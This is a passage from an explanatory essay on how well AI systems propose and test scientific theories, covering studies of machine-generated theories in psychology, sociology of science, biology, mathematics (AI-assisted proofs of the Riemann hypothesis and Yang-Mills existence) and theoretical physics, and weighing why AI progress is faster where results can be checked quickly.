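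The researchers preregistered three predictions of this theory, publishing them and the planned analysis before collecting any data. In choices like the one above, 100 new participants chose the product with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time (50% would mean no preference). Another 50 people faced choices on which the new theory and an older one predicted opposite answers. Their choices matched the new theory's prediction about 63% of the time when the older theory was weighted adding or take-the-best, and 68% when it was tallying.

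The third result was weak. Adding the same number of points to every rating should make preferences less pronounced, and the share choosing the favoured product did fall, from 77.4% to 74.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

The follow-up study also left out a rival explanation. AutoCog had finished with two theories that had the same error, 0.018. In the second, each person has a threshold and treats any rating at or above it as good enough. The researchers themselves chose the other theory, diminishing returns, because the threshold theory predicted nearly even odds for 54% of the product pairs. They then tested diminishing returns only against the three textbook theories.

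In the example above, a person with a threshold of 1 would prefer A, a person with a threshold of 5 would prefer B, and anyone in between would be indifferent. If low thresholds are more common than high ones, this theory also predicts that most people would prefer A. The study therefore gives good evidence that differences at the low end of the scale matter more, but weaker evidence about the mechanism.

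Jagadish and colleagues say this pattern had not been reported before and that it echoes prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. Prospect theory was almost certainly in the language model's training data. AutoCog's contribution was to apply a known idea to a task where nobody had reported it, as human theorists often do.

### What people had already decided

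Before the first cycle, the researchers had supplied:

- the task and its instructions, with two products per choice, no feedback and at most 100 choices per person;
- the space of experiments, in which AutoCog could vary only the number of experts, their accuracies, the rating scale and the pairs of products;
- the form of the models, which had to turn ratings and earlier choices into probabilities and include a standard rule for random errors;
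- the two starting theories.

AutoCog does not check whether a program matches its verbal description, so a person has to read both before relying on the explanation. We also cannot tell from the study how well human psychologists would have done with the same budget.

### Seventy-three scholars and 25 models

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared people and machines directly on a different problem. They asked 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral scholars to theorise about which academic papers discuss racial inequality and which discuss gender inequality.

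The contributors received a list of features, such as the estimated share of female authors and whether a paper appeared in a social science journal. They predicted which features, and which of 78 possible pairs of features, would most strongly indicate whether a paper discussed each topic, and in which direction. They also drew a causal diagram and wrote an explanation. After seeing the results, they could revise their theories.

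The benchmark came from machine learning models that the team had fitted to the papers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with it, 0 is the level of chance, and −1 means that every direction is wrong. For example, if the benchmark lists five features and a theorist names three of them with the right direction and two that are not on the list, the score is 0.6. The group scores below come from pooling everyone's predictions:

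| Task | Average person | Average model | All people | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models did much better than people on pairs of features for race and slightly better on single features for gender. The differences on single features for race and pairs for gender were negligible. In groups, people did better than the models on single features for both race and gender, although only the difference for race is statistically significant. Groups of models did better than groups of people on pairs for race, but that difference could be due to chance.

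People gained more from pooling because their mistakes were more varied. Suppose ten theorists each name two correct features and three wrong ones. The two correct features will get the most votes if the wrong answers are scattered, but pooling doesn't help if all ten choose the same wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' data, people's predictions and errors were on average 86% more diverse than the models', and the human advantage on single features remained in groups of equal size.

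Both sides made some of the same mistakes. The share of female authors was among the strongest signs that a paper discussed race, but only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it. Only six picked the share of Asian authors as a sign that a paper discussed gender, though it was also a strong one. Most contributors seem to have assumed that gender-related features matter only for papers on gender, and likewise for race.

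### Longer theories and higher ratings

Before receiving the results, the models typically produced diagrams with about seven causal paths and five latent variables (quantities not measured directly, such as a motive or a social norm). People drew about five paths and two latent variables. The models' explanations were also more than twice as long as people's.

Judges who did not know where the theories came from rated the models' theories higher than the human scientists'. A language model rated all the theories, and two senior academics rated a sample. The language model gave higher ratings to theories with more causal paths, but those theories did not make more accurate predictions. Li and colleagues conclude that some of the complexity was ornamental.

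For example, suppose the theory is that women are more likely to study gender, so papers with more female authors discuss it more often. A theorist could add personal experience as an intermediate step and journal norms as a second causal path. The theory is now richer and looks more thorough, but it makes the same prediction as before.

"Ornamental" may be a little too harsh, because a benchmark of correlations can't show whether the models' extra steps are real. Li and colleagues also report that people achieved more accuracy per path and per word, but this is almost inevitable given that people wrote half as much and scored about the same. The finding about the judges is more worrying, because if experts prefer elaborate theories regardless of predictive accuracy, their high ratings of a machine's theory are weak evidence that it is true.

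The human explanations were also more varied. The team turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On average, the human texts were 2.4 times as far from their group's centre as the machine texts were from theirs. For each task, a clustering program put at least 92% of the models' explanations into a dense core, but at most 32% of the human ones. This variety improved the human groups' predictions, though variety is not valuable in itself, since a wrong theory can be very original.

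### Changing one's mind

After seeing the results, the models revised their theories more than people did, with an average change in meaning that was 42% larger. But people revised their theories more when their predictions had been less accurate, while the models revised theirs by about the same amount however wrong they had been.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for this difference. One is that people may be slow to give up a theory they have committed to, even one they wrote an hour or two earlier. The other is that the models may be writing a new answer to a longer prompt rather than revising a belief. Either way, the human pattern seems more sensible, since people whose predictions were right have little reason to change their theory. AutoCog handles this with a scaffold that replaces a theory only after comparing its errors with its rival's.

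All these scores are seriously limited because the benchmark is correlational. Papers with more female authors may discuss gender more often because women choose the topic, because the topic attracts women to a field, or because both are common in certain disciplines. These three theories predict the same correlation, so they would get the same score. A theorist could also be right about a cause but get a low score because a stronger correlation hides its effect.

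The conditions may also have favoured the models. The variables were fixed, answers had to fit a set format, and the models may have seen the dataset's published papers in training. The human contributors had no financial incentive to be accurate. Li and colleagues describe the project as a single case study.

### Models of kidneys and neurons

In the life sciences, a theory is often a mechanistic model, a program that simulates the parts of a system and how they affect one another. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, divides the work into constraining, building and interpreting such models. The same researchers developed a method for this work with colleagues at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim.

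Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, keep a population of candidate programs. For each program, they estimate how probable it makes the real measurements, averaged over all plausible values of its parameters. They copy the programs that do well, drop the others, ask a language model to write revised versions, and repeat the process.

The averaging penalises flexibility that a model doesn't need. Suppose one model gives equal probability to every whole number from 1 to 10, and another gives equal probability to 3 and 4 only. If the measurement is 4, the first model gave it a probability of 1/10 and the second 1/2, so the second gets five times the weight. If the measurement is 6, the second model is ruled out because it gave that result a probability of zero. Additional causal paths count against a model under this score unless they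 make the data more probable, even though they may impress a human judge.

In one test, the researchers took a published model of how the kidney regulates potassium and removed the part that describes the hormone aldosterone. The method had only measurements at five times for each of four diets, but it converged on a narrow family of mechanisms close to the one removed. The result is less impressive because the original model had been public since 2022, and the language model may have reproduced it from its training data.

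The second test started from a standard model of how a neuron fires and used recordings from ten real neurons. Models with an additional slow potassium current, called the M-current, ranked first in nine of ten runs. This current helps explain why a neuron fires less and less often under a constant stimulus. Here too, the method found something physiologists have known about for decades.

More usefully, the method found several models that paired the M-current with another channel, and different choices of the second channel explained the recordings about equally well. Had it returned only its best model, a reader might have concluded that the data identified both channels. From the whole set, a biologist can see that the evidence for a slow current is strong but that identifying the second channel needs another experiment, such as blocking it with a drug. The benefit is in interpretation,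 since a simpler version that kept only one candidate at a time found models that fitted the data at least as well.

Additional kinds of data can also narrow the choice of theory. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish, whose true mechanism the researchers knew. A model can predict neural activity well and still have the wrong mechanism, but data on which neurons connect to which helped an AI-driven search recover the right one.

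### Theories from 13,744 papers

A theory can also come from reading existing papers, without new data. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for AI. A user asks a question, and Theorizer finds up to 100 relevant papers, extracts their findings into a common format, and writes theories. Each theory contains one or more laws, the conditions under which they should hold, and the evidence for them. The system produced 2,856 theories about AI and language processing.

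To test the theories, Jansen and colleagues let the system use papers published up to June 2025 and checked its predictions against papers from the following six months. They compared it with the same language model working from memory alone, and asked for either accurate or novel theories:

| | Predictions that later papers supported | Laws that later papers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from memory | 88% | 45% |
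| Accurate, with papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novel, from memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novel, with papers | 61% | 16% |

Reading the papers hardly made a difference for safe theories but helped much more with novel ones. The novel theories were still right much less often than the safe ones, and most remained untested. The model was also overconfident about its novel laws, giving those it wrote after reading papers a 76% chance of being true on average.

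A score of 90% may not mean much in this field. Researchers mostly publish methods that work, so published results will usually support a law that says some technique improves performance. Language models also checked the laws, and there were no human theories for comparison. Many of the laws are closer to regularities than to theories. The same is true of Kepler's laws, which Jansen and colleagues use as an example of what a theory does.

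### What remains of the claim that machines don't theorise

AI systems can propose new theories that predict human behaviour. AutoCog proposed a mechanism, diminishing sensitivity, that was not among its starting theories, and people who had taken no part in its development mostly behaved as the mechanism predicts. The idea is arguably borrowed, but by that standard many human theories wouldn't count as new either. Machine-made theories can also predict as well as human ones. In Li and colleagues' study, the average model at least matched the average scholar on three tasks, and both failed on the fourth.

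People still decide what a theory should be about. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) distinguishes searching for an answer within a given problem from creating the problem, and asks where the basic concepts, or "primitives", come from. In all these studies, people supplied most of them. AutoCog received products, experts and accuracies, the 25 models received a list of variables, and the neuron model already had most of its channels.

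AutoCog could discover that people discount high ratings, but not that they choose differently when a friend is watching, because none of the experiments open to it included a friend. This doesn't prove that a machine given more freedom would fail, but almost all the agents in ULTRADISCOVERY failed when they had to come up with a concept that was missing from their instructions.

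## Does the division hold in mathematics and theoretical physics?

The division holds only in part. AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and the best systems do well-defined calculations in theoretical physics about as accurately as specialists. Some of the proofs needed new ideas, so a division in which machines supply the "what" and people the "why" is too simple. But mathematicians do not yet understand the most famous of these proofs, and no AI system has led a major discovery in physics.

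### How a mathematician and a model proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how irregular the spacing of the prime numbers can be. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes up to a number x. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, from x = 2,657 upwards, this estimate is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π). Up to ten billion, there are 455,052,511 primes, and the estimate is too high by 3,104, well within the limit of about 91,600.

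Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function has a real part of ½, except for those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. By 2021, computers had confirmed this pattern for more than 12 trillion zeros, but nobody could show why the next one had to fit it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for instance, the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what.

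The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To bound the number of points on a curve, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every one of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so if each zero counts 20 times, at most 50 are distinct. The difficulty is that mathematicians define this repeated counting, or multiplicity, with derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives.

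Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested how to imitate multiplicity there, using a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Studying the primes up to X would take √X lifts, or a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of others like it.

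So the person chose the analogy, and the model supplied at least one of the ideas that made it work. Nearly all the evidence for this is Alpöge's own account. He works for the company that makes Claude, which gives him a reason to praise the model, although in doing so he also plays down his own role. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses Alpöge's role and thinks that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An earlier project that Anthropic describes gives some support for this view, since Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis and produced only a partial result on the zeta function as a by-product. But we don't know how much of the later success came from Alpöge's guidance and how much from better models or other new results. One such result may be OpenAI's on "Stepanov determinants", which had already been announced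 and is the first entry in Alpöge's timeline, dated 6 October.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

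Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore establishes the hypothesis using only principles that mathematicians already accepted, which nobody had been able to do before.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version of the proof, about 220 times shorter, that passed the same kinds of checks. They also posted a "readable" edition of the short proof, which has 300,000 lines, so making the proof clearer was evidently a different task from making it shorter.

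### Does the proof explain why the hypothesis is true?

Two proofs of the same theorem can differ in how much they explain. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One can prove this with algebra. If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². One can also start with a single dot and add L-shaped borders of 3, 5, 7 and so on, each of which makes the next larger square. Both proofs are valid, but many people feel that only the drawing shows them why the rule is true.

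Nobody can yet take in the Riemann proof in this way. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide's 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that inequality to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proves. This casts no doubt on the theorem, since the Lean code has passed its checks, but a person who wants to follow the whole argument has to read the code.

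In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. A proof about fluid flow that people can read came first, and the Riemann proof came last. The ranking is useful because it allows for understanding to come later. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Riemann proof massively, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, thinks it will take years to distil the ideas.

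De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must give people insight. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners had similarly complained that famous problems are only a proxy for understanding. "Empty" seems to me too strong a word for the result, because a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof.

Gary Miller and Eric Bach's method for testing whether a number is prime is an example of this. If the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, a composite number n must fail a simple test for at least one base up to 2(ln n)², so a 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 quick tests. This guarantee used to be conditional on the hypothesis but no longer is.

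An explanation of a machine-checked proof also needs to be checked separately. According to Torres, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the written and Lean versions of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in September, and found that the two did not correspond, so the computer had certified a different argument from the one people were reading.

### A theory that physicists already trusted

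Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed their theory in 1954. It is the basis of the Standard Model of particles and forces, and it describes the gluons that hold quarks together inside protons. Its predictions agree very well with experiments. But at very small distances the calculations produce infinite quantities, and nobody had shown that the techniques for removing them rest on a consistent mathematical theory. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires proving that such a theory exists in four dimensions and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a positive mass even though gluons have none.

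In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang-Mills theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks, exists, but the mass gap remained open. The company gave the material to a committee of five experts under the Nobel laureate David Gross. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the group's purpose as interpreting the AI result. According to its statement of 3 November, the committee first checked whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

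Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that checking the proof's validity was easy, since a computer can do it, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, someone might announce that they have found the largest prime below 100 but prove only that their number is a prime below 100. The proof would be valid, but 89 would meet that condition as well as 97. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

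Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on. Ren Pingsheng (2026) writes in the Chinese science magazine *Fanpu* that mathematicians had laid out the rough route in the 1980s, and that what remained was mostly calculation too painful for people. If so, this proof contains fewer new ideas than the Riemann proof, though its written version alone has 1,147 pages and the committee admitted it did not fully understand the argument.

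Ren also reports an objection that OpenAI exaggerated in claiming to have solved half of the prize problem, because the official problem excludes "weak" existence proofs of this kind. Either way, the proof gives physicists a reason to believe their techniques have a sound basis. It does not change the theory's predictions or explain how massless gluons form particles with mass.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

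In physics, the best evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). It contains 50 research problems, collected from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes, whose answers were not publicly available. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. Most require adapting a known calculation to a new case.

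In one example, the agent has to find the Page time, a stage in the way a black hole releases information, for a particular model black hole. A published paper does a similar calculation in five dimensions. The agent has to find that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, solve them numerically while avoiding trouble at the end points, and read off the answer. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them. Each agent tried all 50 problems once with web search and once without:

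| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost $2.33 each on average. Removing web search made little difference, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Such knowledge helps with problems that adapt earlier work, but it would help less with a question that nobody has written about.

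Progress was very fast. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al.) found that AI left most research-level problems unsolved. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 60% of the TheoPhysEval problems in preliminary results from September. Astra then reached nearly 90%. Its score finally rose to 49 out of 50 because the answer key changed, with no change in Astra's answers. Astra kept identifying several of the human answers as wrong, and when the experts rechecked their work, they found subtle errors.

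The researchers rechecked only the problems where Astra's answer differed from the key, so corrections could only raise its score. But experts confirmed each error, and Astra is unlikely to have matched a wrong answer by chance, because the answers are hard to guess. Andreas Karch, one of the physicists who had made a mistake, now gives Astra one of his old papers each day, and it nearly always returns a comment. Ren warns that a model told to look for errors will always report something, so those comments need checking too.

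The one problem that no agent solved gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. The agent had to infer a law, whereas the other problems required it to apply one. A single problem is not enough to show a general weakness, and this one also depended on a play on words.

### Deriving from a theory and proposing one

Calculations like these derive consequences from an existing theory. Proposing a new theory is a different task, as an example from astronomy shows. Urbain Le Verrier's calculations from Newton's theory had led observers to Neptune, and in 1859 he tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. He suggested that unseen bodies were circling closer to the Sun. No such bodies exist, and because the theory itself was wrong, no derivation from it could have given the right answer.

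Einstein's general relativity, from 1915, replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. In this theory, the orbit of a planet turns with each revolution by an additional angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, G the gravitational constant, c the speed of light, a the planet's average distance and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. For Mercury, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206. This gives 0.1035 seconds of arc per revolution and, over the 415 revolutions in a century, 43 seconds of arc, the amount that astronomers had been unable to explain. Getting from Einstein's equations to 43 is a well-defined calculation of the kind in TheoPhysEval. Thinking of curvature in the first place is not.

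The distinction is less sharp in mathematics. Logically, every proof derives its conclusion from axioms, but the axioms don't specify which objects to construct along the way. Claude's chain of theta lifts was an invention of this sort. A computer could check whether it worked, whereas Einstein's proposal, as a theory of nature, also had to be true of nature.

Anthropic's recent results on black holes, which Ren describes, also fall on the deriving side. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page found that a certain theoretical universe full of hot gas turns into one containing a black hole at a critical temperature. Researchers can study this change in an equivalent quantum theory without gravity. By 2003 they had set out the calculation that would show whether the change there is sudden or gradual, but it was too laborious to finish. Several copies of Claude did it independently, compared their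 steps, and found that the change is sudden. The second result is a limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a universe with only two dimensions of space, found using a method borrowed from the study of how to pack spheres. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

Some developers build this division into their systems. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system meant to turn a researcher's hypothesis about machine learning into a manuscript with proofs and experiments, using no more than ten human interventions. The developers estimate that this often takes about a thousand prompts with ordinary tools. They write that the system does not come up with the research idea, and add "Yet" in a footnote.

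Its 23 agents work on separate theoretical and experimental tracks. When the tracks shared everything, their agents adopted the same framing and blind spots, so the tracks now exchange information only at set points. The experiments matter because a theorem in this field can be valid and still be of little use for understanding real neural networks, for instance because it assumes a network of infinite width. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that the system can check whether a manuscript's parts exist and fit together, but not whether its science is correct or new, which remains the researcher's responsibility.

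### Why quantum gravity has no answer key

Physicists often say that AI has not led discoveries because the deepest open questions, unlike well-defined calculations, have no verifier. Chandra and colleagues describe research as constructing a theory, asking the right questions of it, and then turning those questions into calculations. In their experience, agents excel at the last step but are not good at moving to an easier and equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. The problems agents suggest also tend to dwell on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they could not quantify these impressions.

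Quantum gravity is the clearest example. Quantum mechanics and general relativity have each passed every test, but they conflict, and physicists want a theory that covers both. Unlike the Yang–Mills problem, this one has no agreed statement. Daniel Harlow of MIT, whom Ren quotes, says that no Lean certificate could establish that something is the theory of quantum gravity. Most of his work is deciding what to do, and by the time he can calculate anything he may be 95% finished.

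There is also no feasible experiment. To observe quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a particle accelerator about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. With the same magnets, the ring's radius grows in proportion to the energy, so it would have to increase from about 4.3 kilometres to about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ kilometres, or 450 light years. Without data, consistency is not enough to show that a theory is correct. Marcela Carena, who directs Canada's Perimeter Institute, told Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller of *The New York Times* (2026) that a theory can be free of contradictions and still not be the one that describes nature.

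Ren reports that a Stanford theorist who also works for OpenAI proposed a way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics in four dimensions. The paper, from 25 November, followed months of calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra. Critics replied that it either assumed the hardest steps or left them for later, such as showing that the theory has the symmetries of general relativity. Experts now have to argue about each step, and they could not test the theory even if they all agreed that it was consistent.

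Other physicists expect AI to overcome the obstacle soon. Ren reports one prediction that AI will do most of the creative steps by next summer and that people will no longer understand its work a year after that. Another is that the world's best theoretical physicist will be a machine within five years. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises an AI start-up, hopes that physicists will use AI to build "intellectual skyscrapers". Some of these forecasts come from people with a stake in the industry, but earlier forecasts that AI would take much longer to solve the great problems of mathematics have just turned out badly wrong.

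The lack of a verifier is also only a partial explanation. It makes a theory of quantum gravity hard to confirm whoever proposes it, and human physicists have not settled the question either. In some other areas of physics, experiments could test a theory proposed by an AI system. Laboratories can readily measure high-temperature superconductors, for example, but physicists have had no agreed theory of them since their discovery in 1986. No AI system has proposed one, which is better evidence of a weakness in proposing theories than the lack of an AI theory of quantum gravity. The evidence is not yet strong, because GPT-6 Astra came out only in September.

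## What explains the gap between results and theory, and is it closing?

The difficulty of checking an answer probably explains more of the gap than any other proposed cause. AI systems have improved fastest where a computer can check their work within seconds, including in some theoretical work, such as proofs. There is much less sign that the gap is closing where a check takes months or where experts disagree about what would count as a check. Missing training data and a narrow range of ideas probably also contribute.

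### One battery material and four causes

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that today's agents are useful assistants, but argue that bigger models and better scaffolds won't make them independent scientists. They give four reasons and illustrate each with the search for a solid electrolyte. An electrolyte is the part of a battery that lets ions (charged atoms) move between the electrodes. In most lithium batteries it is a flammable liquid. A solid would be safer, but it must conduct ions well, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture.

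Bisht and colleagues argue that one cause is that people give AI systems whichever problems are easy to measure. The program MatterGen can generate materials for any target its user specifies, but a battery scientist still has to decide whether the field needs better conductivity more than easier manufacture. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary who judged progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. They cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. This is a correlation, and the most productive scientists may have taken up AI first. The finding also concerns which questions people ask, so it can't explain why a system given a question returns a result without a good explanation.

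Another proposed cause is that models learn from published papers, which often omit practical knowledge and failed attempts. Chemists who make solid electrolytes know which recipes leave unwanted by-products, even when the published method doesn't mention them. Several groups may have tried a material and given up on it without publishing the result. Bisht and colleagues cite good evidence that such failures are informative. In 2016, a program trained on one laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses chose better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

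In a later experiment, researchers trained a program to predict the outcome of a type of reaction for which they had only 22 successful examples. Training on the successes alone raised its accuracy from 52.9% to 54.9%, while adding 748 failures raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, the program did better without the failures. A computer had generated the failures, so people may not always need to recover them from old notebooks. But these studies are about predicting whether a reaction will work, and they provide less evidence about why machines have trouble with theory.

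Bisht and colleagues also object that many benchmarks test only a single prediction. Research often becomes interesting when a prediction fails. Suppose a simulation gives a candidate electrolyte high conductivity, but the laboratory measures a low one. A system rewarded for agreement between the two might drop the material. A scientist would ask whether the simulation had treated the sample as one perfect crystal, when the real one consists of many small grains whose boundaries slow the ions down. The scientist could then use the measurement to improve the theory.

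Few computer-designed materials are measured. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and by the time of publication other researchers had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this is not a success rate. Experimental feedback is not enough by itself, though. In ARIA's simulated worlds, Albert received the outcome of every experiment and still failed to identify many of the rules.

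### Twelve models with similar ideas

The fourth proposed cause is preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers people prefer. Bisht and colleagues suspect that this biases a model's ideas towards what those people already believe. A model asked for a new electrolyte would then suggest the electrolyte families that are already common in the literature.

To see how similar models' ideas are, they gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. For each paper, every model proposed a new hypothesis that extended the work, and did so ten times. A program then compared the hypotheses by meaning, with a similarity of 1 for identical ones:

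| Hypotheses compared | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, two models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from two companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar to each other as repeated hypotheses from one model. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained an estimated 2.9 distinct ideas, and one hypothesis from each of ten models contained 3.6. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers reached only 6.5 by this estimate, so 3.6 should be compared with 6.5 rather than with ten. Still, using ten models instead of one closed only about a fifth of the gap between 2.9 and 6.5.

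This is good evidence that models converge, but it doesn't show that preference training is the cause. The researchers did not test versions of the models without that training, and all the models were presumably trained on much of the same literature. They also told the models to base their hypothesis on a gap that the paper itself identified, which would make anyone's answers more alike. No scientists did the task for comparison, but in Li and colleagues' study of theories about academic papers, people's predictions varied much more than the models', so the convergence is probably real.

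Convergence does the most harm when the consensus is wrong. In 1982 the chemist Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think that a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded it. Many of Shechtman's colleagues were hostile to the finding for years, and he won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. A scientific community can survive a mistaken majority if a few members disagree, but a laboratory that consults ten similar models may get the same wrong answer from all of them.

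### Seconds for a proof, months for a material

Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument because a proof assistant accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation for an electrolyte takes hours and gives only a rough indication of stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the measurements.

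The exemption suggests a simpler explanation, that AI progress depends on how easily results can be checked. The models that prove theorems have also had preference training, and the papers they learned from also leave out failed attempts. If these were the main obstacles, they should have prevented new ideas in mathematics, but Claude contributed at least one to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

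Developers can use a fast verifier in training, to reward a model for correct answers many times over. A system can also use one during research, by making many attempts and keeping those that pass, which partly makes up for a narrow range of ideas. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the unusual idea that a problem needs, it has a 99.3% chance of producing it at least once in 5,000 attempts. Checking all 5,000 one after another takes about 14 hours if each check takes ten seconds, but 1,250 years if each takes three months.

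Trends in general AI capabilities provide some evidence for this. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning (training by reward) and let models reason for longer. The exception was an index of machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests developers had not focused on training models for such conditions.

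How hard a claim is to check also fits many of the cases in science better than the division between results and theory does. AutoCog could test a theory of human choice on 25 people for about $20 in payments, and it produced a theory that held up in new tests. Kosmos drew a doubtful conclusion about the metabolism of cooled mice, and the decisive check would have required new laboratory measurements over time.

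But a verifier is only useful once there is an idea to verify. In ULTRADISCOVERY, the simulated world with hidden individuals, experiments were very easy to run, yet the agents almost never came up with the missing concept. The account also risks being unfalsifiable, because after any success we can say the result must have been easy to check. To test it, we have to estimate how hard results are to check before we see where newer models improve.

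The proposed causes lead to different expectations:

| If the main obstacle is | Newer models should |
|---|---|
| The choice of measurable problems | Get better at solving problems but not at choosing them |
| Missing failures and unwritten know-how | Improve slowly in laboratory science until someone records that knowledge |
| Preference training | Continue to propose similar ideas |
| Benchmarks without experimental feedback | Score higher without making more discoveries |
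| The cost of checking | Improve quickly wherever checks are cheap, in theory as well as in results |

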